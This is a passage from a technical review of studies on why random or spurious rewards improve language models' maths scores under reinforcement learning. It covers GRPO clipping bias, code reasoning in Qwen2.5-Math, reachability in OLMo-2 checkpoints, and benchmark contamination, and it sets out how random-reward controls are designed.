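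Runs without the clip function varied enormously around their average, and some reached high accuracy. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, as Mao and colleagues also note, and it may matter mainly by making the outcome more consistent. The single-update runs were stable, but they made an eighth as many updates, so their 650 steps contain as many updates as about 81 ordinary steps. Ordinary runs had already gained by step 50, so the shortage of updates probably does not explain the whole difference, but it still confounds the comparison.

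### Algorithms that stay flat

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on questions from the MATH dataset, using random and then true rewards. RLOO and REBEL stay close to the true policy gradient. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, without clipping or dividing by the standard deviation. REBEL fits the change in the model's log-probabilities to differences in reward. GRPO and PPO, an older related method, both use clipping.

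RLOO and REBEL left performance flat under random rewards and raised it under true rewards, as the theory predicts. PPO and GRPO could change performance considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised the model's score with one random seed and lowered it with another.

Oertell and colleagues attribute the difference to two shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, clipping and division by the standard deviation. Clipping is the likelier source, because the division cannot create a bias when rewards are coin flips: every answer still has the same distribution of advantages. But an unbiased random walk with large enough steps could also make one seed go up and another go down. A bias towards the model's habits should push different runs the same way, at least in how often those habits appear, but two seeds are too few to distinguish a bias from noise.

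Their second experiment is cleaner because it involves no language model. A learner repeatedly chooses between two options with the same average reward, a setup called a two-armed bandit. REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, showed no tendency towards either option, while GRPO drifted towards whichever one the learner was initially more likely to choose.

The formula for the average gradient suggests why clipping can favor the option a learner already prefers, even when rewards are random. Suppose the learner chooses option A with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.1. A cannot reach its upper clipping limit of 1.08, and it would fall to its lower limit of 0.72 only if B almost tripled. In practice, only B's limits matter. Clipping pulls B down when random updates carry it above 0.12 and up when they carry it below 0.08. Because the gradient of a ratio is proportional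 to the ratio itself, the downward pull has a strength of at least 1.2 and the upward pull a strength of at most 0.8. B therefore loses probability over many rounds.

The bandit shows that GRPO's bias is real and does not depend on mathematics or memorised answers, but it does not show that the bias is large enough to matter in a language model, where each update is tiny.

### Is the clipping effect large enough?

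Chen and colleagues argue that clipping cannot supply a meaningful learning signal. They split GRPO's objective into the part that would exist without clipping and the correction that clipping adds at the upper limit, then bound the average size of each. The correction is large only if clipping acts often. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping acted on about 0.1% of tokens and never on more than 0.2%. With answers of 4,096 tokens and the learning rate, clip range and group size that Shao and colleagues used, the part without clipping is at least 17 times larger than the correction.

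Under random rewards, a small steady push on the weights can eventually outweigh much larger noise. The noise points a different way at each update, so it largely cancels over time. Over n updates, the movement it causes grows like √n, while the movement from a steady push grows like n. A steady push 17 times weaker than the noise would overtake it after about 17² = 289 updates, and a run of 300 steps with eight updates each contains 2,400.

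This is the most favourable case for the clipping account. The correction also depends on the random advantages, so it will not always point the same way. The bound compares the sizes of terms in the objective, but training follows their gradients. If clipping's share of the gradient is closer to its share of the tokens, one in a thousand, a steady push would need about a million updates to overtake the noise. The bound therefore does not rule out the clipping account, though the rarity of clipping counts against it. Chen and colleagues measured that rarity in their own runs, and a set-up with more updates per batch would clip more often.

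Their experiments challenge Shao and colleagues' result more directly. In these experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times with clipping and several times without, using the same DeepScaleR questions and main settings as Shao and colleagues. Accuracy on MATH-500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, nearly the opposite of the earlier result.

The two groups partly agree. Chen and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which fits the claim that clipping concentrates a model on what it already favours. The groups disagree about whether this concentration raises scores. Chen and colleagues saw scores improve both when entropy fell and when it rose.

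### Gains outside the Qwen-Math models

If random rewards helped only Qwen2.5-Math, the likely cause would be something peculiar to that family, such as its tendency to reason in code or its exposure to the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that the cause is memorised answers. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for gains outside that family.

Random rewards also improved R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Without clipping, they raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the updates grew out of control and the score dropped sharply. With clipping, the model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved steadily early in training on past AIME problems.

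Training on the same AIME problems did not improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not match the larger model's gains even on the easier questions, although Shao and colleagues had reported that it improved after a slow start.

These results make it hard to argue that random rewards work only on Qwen2.5-Math. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that the gains come from memorised answers, because Chen and colleagues state that the base and teacher models behind the Llama variant both show contamination on MATH-500. Their better argument against memorisation is that the 1.5B model gained little, although it may also have seen the test questions. The Llama variant's starting score could also be too low, because models of this kind write long solutions and the runs capped them at 8,192 tokens.

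The models that gained had already learned to reason at length from other training. The plain Llama models in the earlier study lacked that training and got worse under random rewards. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' view that random rewards draw out abilities a model already has, if those abilities include more than reasoning in code.

### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues offer their own explanation for why stronger models gain more. Take a group of G answers, of which n are correct. With true rewards, GRPO subtracts the group average, n/G, from each correct answer's reward of 1, so the correct answers together receive n(1 − n/G). Coin flips reward some wrong answers and pass over some correct ones, so the correct answers receive something else. The "damage" is the shortfall from n(1 − n/G). Under fair coin flips,

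average damage = n(G − n)/G, and variance of the damage = n(G − n)/(4G).

For a group of 16:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Average damage | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0.44 |

A model that gets 14 of 16 answers right suffers less damage than one that gets 8 right, and the damage varies less. Chen and colleagues also prove that once most answers are correct, most of the damage arises in groups where unrewarded correct answers outnumber rewarded wrong ones. They argue that missing some correct answers does less harm than reinforcing wrong ones, so strong models are more likely to improve.

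Accuracy curves fluctuate much more for models that start near 50% than for those near 70%. The variance formula explains this well, because it predicts the largest fluctuations when half the answers are correct.

The formulas are worse at explaining why scores rise. The average damage, n(G − n)/G, equals n(1 − n/G), the total that true rewards would have given the correct answers. Coin-flip rewards therefore cancel the whole signal on average, however strong the language model is. A strong model loses less only because true rewards would have given it less. A model with 2 correct answers out of 16 also suffers the same average damage as one with 14. The formulas explain why a strong model should be hard to harm, but a gain requires a push toward correct answers, and they don't include one.

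Mao and colleagues also object on experimental grounds. They trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical answers with identical coin-flip rewards, and the later checkpoint gained more on average. Both checkpoints had the same number of correct answers in each group, so that number cannot explain the difference.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
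|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten Qwen, Llama and OLMo2 models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Two Qwen2.5-Math models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, QwQ-32B |
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR and past AIME problems |
| Random rewards, with clipping | Consistent gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Up on one seed, down on another | Sometimes down on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, up on the Llama variant |
| Random rewards, without clipping | No gain on average, a few high runs | Flat (with RLOO and REBEL) | Often up |

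The sharpest conflict is between Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues over Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two teams used the same data, learning rate, group size and clip range, but different prompts. Shao and colleagues trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and Chen and colleagues with the default of verl, a training framework. Both prompts ask for a boxed answer, but changing the prompt can move this model's score by 20 points, so the difference in wording could affect how much room the model had to improve. The teams may also have used different numbers of updates per batch, which matters because clipping has no effect on the first update on each batch.

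The training questions matter as well. Chen and colleagues trained the same 7B model on DeepScaleR and on past AIME problems, and got a gain only with DeepScaleR. Mao and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training questions were mathematical. With questions from general conversations, the model improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC, another set of contest problems. The rewards carried no information in either case, so the questions must influence which behaviours the updates strengthen.

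Chance could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Every group that ran several seeds without clipping found wide variation, and each team ran so few seeds that its results could have been lucky or unlucky. Running one team's code with the other's prompt, on ten or more seeds with and without clipping, would settle much of the dispute over this one model.

Both teams claim more than the evidence supports. The derivation and the bandit both show that GRPO's clipping biases training towards outputs the model already tends to produce. But this bias has not been proven to cause the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because scores also rise in some runs without it.

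### Using random rewards as a control

Shao and colleagues recommend adding a "random arm", a second run that is identical except that its rewards are random. If the random arm gains about as much as the new method, the method's gain does not depend on the information in its reward. That would seriously undermine a claim that the reward teaches something, even if the experimenter doesn't know whether clipping, recall or format repair produced the gain.

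The random-reward arm does not show which of those causes produced a gain. Repeating it with RLOO helps, because a gain that appears with GRPO but not with RLOO probably comes from the algorithm. Repeating it on newly written problems helps test whether the gain comes from recall.

The difference between a method's gain and the gain from random rewards is not necessarily new ability. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, true rewards raised scores 7.7 points more than random rewards did, but part of that gap may be elicitation, since true rewards may draw out existing ability more fully. On OLMo2-7B, random rewards did nothing and true rewards produced a large gain, so the reward's information clearly mattered, but the model may still have learned mostly the answer format.

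Other spurious rewards are also useful controls. Rewarding only the format shows how much of a gain comes from readable answers. Using wrong labels tests whether rewarding the model for reaching some definite, plausible answer is enough to produce the gain. For a method that rewards agreement with the majority, wrong labels may be a fairer comparison than random rewards, because wrong labels and majority votes both favour answers that the model already tends to give.

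A single run with random rewards is weak evidence because results can vary widely between seeds. Oertell and colleagues could have reported either a gain or a loss from GRPO depending on which seed they picked, and in the experiments by Mao and colleagues the best of 16 runs was very different from the average. The random-reward control needs as many seeds as the method under test, and the comparison should be between averages. The control also needs enough steps, because random rewards work more slowly than other rewards. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they took more than 100 steps to show a gain, so a 50-step control would have made any competing reward look informative.

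Experimenters also have to keep the correct answers from influencing the random-reward control. Many training scripts test the model every few steps and save the version with the highest score. Choosing that version uses the correct answers, so the control will show a gain even if training has only changed the weights at random. Experimenters can avoid this by fixing the stopping point in advance and reporting the final model's score, whatever it is.

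## Abilities the base model already had

Shao and colleagues think random rewards help Qwen2.5-Math-7B because clipping amplifies useful behaviours the model already had. A model's "prior" is the behaviour it tends to produce because of earlier training. The prior for a task is strong if a fair share of the model's answers already use an approach that solves it, even if the typical answer fails. Training can then raise the score by making that approach more common.

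Most research on these methods uses models that are already good at mathematics. Shao and colleagues list ten recent papers that draw their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they attribute its popularity to its open weights and high scores on reasoning tests. The Qwen team built the Math versions specifically for mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models are also good at it. If true labels, majority votes, a single example and coin flips all raise such a model's score, readers can learn little about any one method from its gain.

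### Reasoning in code without running it

The best-documented behavior of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code without executing it. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, generated the program's output itself, 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this "code reasoning" and count any response containing the word "python" as an instance. They conjecture that the pretraining data contained many code-assisted solutions. The model stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar test questions, but it stops using code when they rewrite the same questions with a different story.

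Before training, 65.0% of the model's answers on MATH-500 contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct. The overall score is a weighted average:

score = (share with code × accuracy with code) + (share without × accuracy without).

The first version of the paper gives the accuracy without code as 28.0% in its text but 35.0% in a table. The overall score of 49.4% requires a figure of about 28%, and group sizes elsewhere in the paper confirm 28.0%, since they imply 49 correct answers out of 175. The 35.0% may be a mistake, since it is also the share of answers without code.

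Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. If both accuracies stayed the same, the new score would be

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%,

a gain of 10 points, nearly half of the 21.4 points that random rewards produced, with no new skill.

The sum may overstate the gain because the model wrote code for only some problems, and those may have been easier than the others. If it tends to write code for problems that reduce to a calculation, the 60.9% partly reflects easy problems, and the model would score lower using code on the rest.

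The paper also tracks which problems changed style. These counts, which we worked out from its percentages and group sizes, are for the random-reward run after 150 steps, when the score had reached 65.0%:

| Style before → after training | Problems | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words → code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code → words | 57 | 34 | 41 |
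| Words → words | 33 | 15 | 31 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 |

The problems on which the model switched to code account for 64 of the 78 additional correct answers. Accuracy on these problems rose to 69.0%, so there is no sign that they were too hard to solve with code, and the sum does not seem to overstate the gain.

But the switch to code may not account for the whole gain of 64 problems. Accuracy rose by 48 percentage points on the 33 problems that the model answered in words both times, slightly more than the 45 points on the 142 that switched to code. Something other than code must have helped with the 33, such as clearer final answers or less rambling, and it might have helped with the 142 too if the model had kept answering them in words. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the 33 were easier to begin with. Each count also uses only one answer per problem, so some of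 the movement between rows is chance.

Training pushed both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B toward the style of answer that already worked better for them. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Almost all of its gains (93.9%) came from problems where it switched from code to words. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained mostly by switching from words to code.

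### Forcing code and penalising it

The counts above are observations, but forcing responses to open with "Let's solve this using Python" was an intervention. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, to 64.4%. It lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never written code on this test unprompted, by 21.6 points, and that of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.8% to 8.2%.

The 64.4% is above the 60.9% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored on the problems where it used code unprompted, which again suggests that code suits the other problems well enough. But the opening line does more than increase the use of code. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in nearly all its answers, so switching the remaining 7.8% to code at its usual accuracy should have lowered its score by less than two points, but its score fell by 19.4 points. The line may have removed a useful opening step or led the model to write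 a worse kind of code. The prompt experiment therefore shows that the Qwen2.5-Math models respond well to this instruction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of code.

Training gave a similar result. Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", whether or not it was correct. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. The Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had from the prompt, while other models improved little.

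To suppress code, the team changed the rules so that an answer earned a reward only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended on the original reward:

- The format reward stopped helping, which fits the idea that it had worked by increasing code.
- Wrong labels raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. On the harder AMC and AIME contests, they still helped but by less.
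- True labels still produced gains.

The code explanation fits the wrong-label result least well. If extra code caused that gain, banning code should have reduced it on MATH-500 as well. Shao and colleagues suggest that the reward drew out other good habits, such as not repeating text, and they present code as a case study rather than a complete explanation. The ban can't test random rewards in the same way, because a coin flip that never rewards code is no longer random.

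The ban on code helped models that used code badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-trained model that wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, got worse under the format and wrong-label rewards alone. With the ban added, it gained 8.9 points under the format reward and 5.5 under the wrong-label reward. A reward that contains no information about correct answers can still help if it discourages a behavior that hurts performance.

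With true labels, the use of code rose sharply at first and then fell. After 150 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 263 of the 500 problems in words and got about 82% of those right. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of real learning. That is possible, but training with true labels can also reward a model for choosing the style that suits each problem, and so bring out a second ability it already had, which random rewards bring out less often.

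### Measuring the prior before training

Writing code is a habit of particular models, so it can't explain gains in general. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Wu and colleagues who tested the chat template, propose that spurious rewards work when the model's existing abilities fit the task well, which they call strong "model-task alignment". They try to measure this alignment directly, using pass@k before any training.

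They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a relative of GRPO called DAPO, using mathematics questions for the mathematics tests and logic puzzles for the logic tests. Two of the logic tests come from a benchmark called KOR-Bench. Its Operation questions define new mathematical symbols for the model to apply, and its Counterfactual questions are set in worlds where ordinary facts do not hold. SynLogic is a set of 35 types of synthetic puzzle. Scores are percentages:

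| Model and test | Prior | Before | True labels | Random | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | Strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | Strong | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama, Operation | Strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
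| Llama, Counterfactual | Strong | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Random rewards helped both models on the Operation questions, including Llama, which they had not helped on mathematics, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. It also does not depend on memorised answers, since neither model could complete a single Operation question from its opening words.

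Labeling a model's prior as weak or strong only partly predicts its gain from random rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by 8.7 points despite a weak prior, almost exactly as much as they raised Llama's on Operation with a strong one. Llama's score barely changed on Counterfactual, where it started at 86.4% and had little room to improve. The gap between pass@k and pass@1 may predict these gains better than pass@k alone, because it measures how many problems a model can solve but usually doesn't. The study lists a single score for each condition, with no spread across seeds, so a difference of a few points may be noise.

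Format repair could also explain part of Qwen's gains. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, and the team tested it without worked examples. Rewarding it only for giving a readable answer raised its Operation score by 10.0 points, while random rewards raised it by 26.4.

The same study found that other methods needing few or no labeled answers also depend on what the base model could already do. TTRL, which trains on majority votes, doubled Qwen's Operation score from 27.2% to 55.6% but raised its SynLogic score only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Training on a single mathematics question raised Qwen's MATH-500 score to 65.2%, close to the 71.0% from the full dataset. Training on a single logic puzzle improved both models on puzzles of the same type but not of other types.

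Penalising wrong answers without rewarding correct ones worked on mathematics but did not improve Qwen's score on SynLogic, whereas rewarding correct answers alone raised that score to 24.8%. This is probably because making wrong answers less likely helps only if correct answers become more likely as a result, which may not happen when the model seldom produces them.

### Two checkpoints with the same score

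Pass@k measures what a model can produce without further training. Mao and colleagues study what training can elicit from it, using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its original training. The developers of OLMo-2 released many checkpoints, from an early stage of mostly web text to a later "mid-training" stage on a smaller, curated mixture. Mao and colleagues trained each of 37 checkpoints for 500 steps on generated arithmetic word problems, with correct rewards in four runs and coin-flip rewards in eight.

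Two early checkpoints, saved after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of text, each solved seven of 200 problems (3.5%) before this extra training.

| Checkpoint | Before | Four runs with correct rewards | Average | Average of eight random-reward runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 billion tokens | 3.5% | 3.5%, 4.5%, 4.5%, 8.5% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 839 billion tokens | 3.5% | 16.5%, 19.5%, 33.5%, 55.0% | 31.1% | 3.0% |

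Mao and colleagues emphasise the best runs, 8.5% for the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% for the later one. Choosing the best runs makes little difference to the conclusion here, because the later checkpoint's worst run beat the earlier checkpoint's best. The ordinary score evidently did not reflect a real difference between the two checkpoints.

The 3.5% scores come from greedy decoding, and two models that tie on that measure can still differ in how often they are right when they sample. That could explain the difference after training. Each step of this training uses four answers to one question, and it teaches nothing about correctness unless at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong. If one model were right on 0.5% of sampled answers and another on 3%, the first would get about 10 informative steps out of 500 and the second about 57. These success rates are invented, but they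 show how a small difference in sampling accuracy before training can become a large difference afterward. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the two checkpoints on greedy scores only.

The scoring program is another source of doubt because some early checkpoints answer a question and then invent and answer another, and the program may take its number from the second answer. When the program stopped reading at the start of a new question, the score of the checkpoint from the end of the first stage rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. A checkpoint from early in mid-training rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%, which reversed their order. Mao and colleagues could not apply such a rule throughout because they did not have complete outputs from the trained models. Some of the large gains from correct rewards may therefore come from learning to stop after the first answer.

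### Same answers, different learners

Mao and colleagues trained those last two checkpoints on identical answers with identical coin-flip rewards, in 16 matched sets of runs without clipping. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the mid-training checkpoint had written them, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points, respectively.

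The evidence that the mid-training checkpoint changed more is stronger than the evidence that it improved more. Only one of the team's six preplanned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. That test showed that, on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the mid-training checkpoint's score moved further from its starting point, counting both rises and falls. In those same 16 pairs, the mid-training checkpoint did better six times and worse nine times, with one tie. Its average was higher because of a few very good runs.

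In a second experiment, the team took a late mid-training checkpoint that scored 20.5% and replaced its training questions with strings of random tokens. One version of the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, while the other contained only random tokens. Both versions used coin-flip rewards and 32 seeds, and the test still used real arithmetic problems.

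| Training prompt | Best run | Average | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with the instruction | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Random tokens alone | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Both the large gains and the collapses appeared only with the instruction, and the average run with it ended three points lower than it started. The instruction probably leads the model to write something like a solution, so random updates strengthen or weaken the behaviours it uses for arithmetic. Without the instruction, the model writes something else, and the updates have little effect on its arithmetic. The comparison is slightly confounded because the team also removed digits and words such as "solve" from the strings that had no instruction.

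The same contrast appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, where four of eight runs with the instruction gained more than 10 points and none did without it. Runs with the instruction gained 6.6 points on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, one run with the instruction reached 64.0%, but three collapsed and the average fell by 8.9 points. The prior seems to affect whether a random push is more likely to help or harm.

### Reachability as an explanation

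Mao and colleagues bring these results together under the name "reachability", which is how far a model can improve from its current state under a fixed training budget and fixed rules. Formally,

Reach(θ) = the highest value of E[ J(trained model) ] over all permitted training methods,

where θ is the starting model, J is the test score, and E is the average over the randomness of training. For their probe they permit only methods that receive no information about which answers are correct. Random-reward training is one such method, so its average gain is a lower limit on the improvement that such methods can reach.

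The paper describes mid-training checkpoints as "autodidactic", meaning that they improve even under random rewards. The definition uses the average gain, while the paper's most striking claims use the best run. We calculated the average gain from random rewards at each of the twelve mid-training checkpoints, using the published results for each seed. The averages ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Four were negative, only three exceeded 10 points, and the mean over all twelve was under four points. Correct rewards took nearly all of the same checkpoints to about 99%.

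In the random-token experiment, 4 of 32 runs with the instruction gained more than 10 points. If that is the true rate, a researcher who trains eight times has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one such gain. Choosing that run requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that picking one of eight finished runs can pass on at most three bits of information, but they note that one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one. They also chose their learning rate after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs.

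The probe did not detect the paper's best example of hidden ability. Under random rewards, the 462-billion-token and 839-billion-token checkpoints both averaged 3.0%. Their scores differed only under correct rewards, which can teach a model a new ability as well as draw out one it already has.

Reachability is close to circular as an explanation. Saying that a model improved because it could be improved adds nothing unless something measured before training predicts which models can be improved. The term is useful as a name for a quantity that an ordinary score leaves out, and the experiments behind it add evidence that neither the reward nor the sampled answers fully determine the result. The experiments also count against memorised answers and clipping as full explanations, since the problems were newly generated and the shared-answer runs used no clipping.

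What the model had already learned explains the same results more simply. OLMo-2's mid-training data included arithmetic word problems in the same style as the test, among them the training questions from the GSM8K benchmark. Random rewards first produced large gains at the first checkpoint after this data was added. The developers changed the rest of the data and the learning rate at the same point, so the timing doesn't prove that the word problems caused the gains, but practice on this kind of problem is the obvious candidate.

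### Several families, and open training data

OLMo-2's developers published its training data, so a researcher who finds a gain on an OLMo model can search that data for the behaviour that grew. The researcher can also repeat the experiment on checkpoints from before and after the model trained on the relevant data. If the gain appears only in the later checkpoints, and random rewards also produce much of it, the self-improvement training probably drew out an ability the model had already learned from the data. Qwen's developers released the weights but not the full pretraining data, so the idea that Qwen2.5-Math saw many solutions in code remains a conjecture.

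Shao and colleagues recommend testing new reward methods on several model families. The results above suggest that at least one pairing of model and task should have a weak prior, shown by a low pass@k before training. A method that helps only when pass@k is already high is probably eliciting abilities the model already had. By contrast, training with true labels raised Qwen's SynLogic score from 1.5% to 42.6%, four times the score reached with random rewards.

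As with TTRL, a method may fail on a second model family only because its settings suited Qwen, so each family needs its own training run with true labels. If true labels help and the new method doesn't, the problem is probably the method's reward. If true labels don't help either, the set-up may be wrong for that model, or the model may answer correctly too rarely for training to reinforce anything.

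## Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. Developers pretrain models on huge crawls of the web, which include pages where people have posted benchmark problems with their solutions. Pretraining can therefore expose a base model to the test itself, as well as teach it useful habits.

How much contamination helps depends on what the model saw. Seeing only the question helps little, because the test supplies it anyway. A model that also saw the answer can give it without doing any mathematics, and one that saw a worked solution can also produce reasoning that looks sound. A close paraphrase, or the same problem with different numbers, can teach the method but not the exact answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), an audit of recently released models, uses "benchleaking" only for cases where the test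 examples themselves entered training, and "benchmaxxing" for training on similar questions or tuning a model to a benchmark's answer format. Benchmaxxing is hard to distinguish from ordinary practice, since students also prepare for exams with similar problems.

Contamination normally inflates a model's starting score, which leaves less room for a gain. It can explain a gain only if the model had memorized answers it often failed to give, and training made it give them more often.

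### How random rewards could bring out a stored answer

Let m be the share of test questions whose answers the model has stored, q the chance that it retrieves a stored answer, and s its chance of solving any other question. Then

score = m × q + (1 − m) × s.

If training raises only q, the score rises by m times the increase in q. If m is 0.55, q would have to rise by 39 points, for instance from 0.50 to 0.89, to produce the 21.4-point gain from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Nobody has measured q, so this only indicates how large the effect would have to be for recall to explain the gain.

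q can rise even if the reward doesn't identify the right answers. Wu and colleagues build on the argument that clipping protects tokens that already have a very high probability. Memorised text tends to consist of such tokens, so random updates should make the model reproduce it more reliably. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers had high probabilities both before and after training on random rewards. On ten-step arithmetic, the probabilities were more spread out, with 0.5 as a typical value. A token's probability can rise or fall substantially from 0.5, so clipping has little net effect on it.

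The same doubts about whether clipping happens often enough to matter apply to this argument. High probability is also weak evidence that a model memorized an answer, because a model is equally confident about routine algebra. And if the answers were already likely before training, something else must have kept them from being scored as correct. Wu and colleagues suggest that the answer format was the obstacle, and that the model produced the memorized answers once training had fixed it. The gains would then come from recall and format repair together.

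The training questions came from DeepScaleR, not MATH-500, so training probably did not strengthen the stored MATH-500 answers one by one. To increase recitation, it would have had to strengthen a general tendency to recite or remove a general obstacle to reciting.

### Finishing a question from its opening words

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving a model the first 60% of each question, without a chat template, and letting it continue. They measured how often the model wrote the missing 40% word for word, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the full question.

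One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem exactly and reached the right answer, 7. Given the same opening, Llama3.1-8B wrote a different problem.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 questions word for word and answered 53.6% of them correctly. Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, in a version from May 2025 that is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the 100 questions. The table gives the exact-completion rates for several models, including the later Qwen3 series:

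| Model, given 60% of each question | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B (after further training) | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

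The drop to zero on newer problems is hard to explain without contamination, because good guessing would sometimes have worked on AIME 2025 too. The Qwen3 base models show the same pattern, and larger ones complete more.

Qwen3-14B, in the last row, was trained from the pretrained base model and is unlikely to have lost most of what that model had memorized. It has more likely learned to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it, so a low completion rate doesn't show that a chat model is free of contamination.

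The 53.6% and 2.4% for correct answers are also less comparable than they look, because Llama3.1-8B scored only 1.6% on complete MATH-500 questions in the same set-up and so could hardly have done well on fragments. Its instruct version is a better comparison, since it scored 43.6% on complete questions and 15.0% when given only the first 60% of each question. So a model with no sign of heavy contamination can get some fragments right, perhaps because the missing part adds little or a common answer happens to fit.

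The test shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remembers many questions, but not that it remembers their answers. It may recall the rest of a question and then solve it. If its usual accuracy of 72.2% held on the 54.6% of questions that it completed exactly, it would get about 39% of all the questions right. To score the remaining 14 points, it would need to solve about 31% of the other questions, many of which it may have completed with small changes of wording. It could do this without having memorized any answers. Remembering questions in this way gives no advantage on the real test, which shows the whole question.

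The contest problems give better evidence of stored answers. These are Wu and colleagues' averages over 16 sampled answers per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Share of the question shown | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 49.5% | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| 80% | 57.3% | 48.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 45.5% | 40.1% | 14.6% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 31.0% | 37.3% | 14.2% | 0.0% |

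On AIME 2024, the model kept more than three-quarters of its score when it saw only 40% of each question. The problems are hard for it, so it should rarely solve one from scratch, even if it recalls the full question. Most of its score probably comes from a few problems whose solutions it had seen. The contest has only 30 problems, though, so that means about four problems. Wu and colleagues also found coherent reasoning and unexecuted Python code in the answers to the partial questions, which suggests that the training data included worked solutions.

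The chat template seems to suppress recall as well as ordinary problem-solving. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the 60% fragments correctly without the template and 20.2% with it. That is a relative drop of more than 60%, compared with about 30% on complete questions. Training that adapts the model to the template could therefore restore recall too. The comparison is flawed, however, because the template marks the user's message as finished, which discourages the model from completing the fragment.

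### Arithmetic that nobody has published

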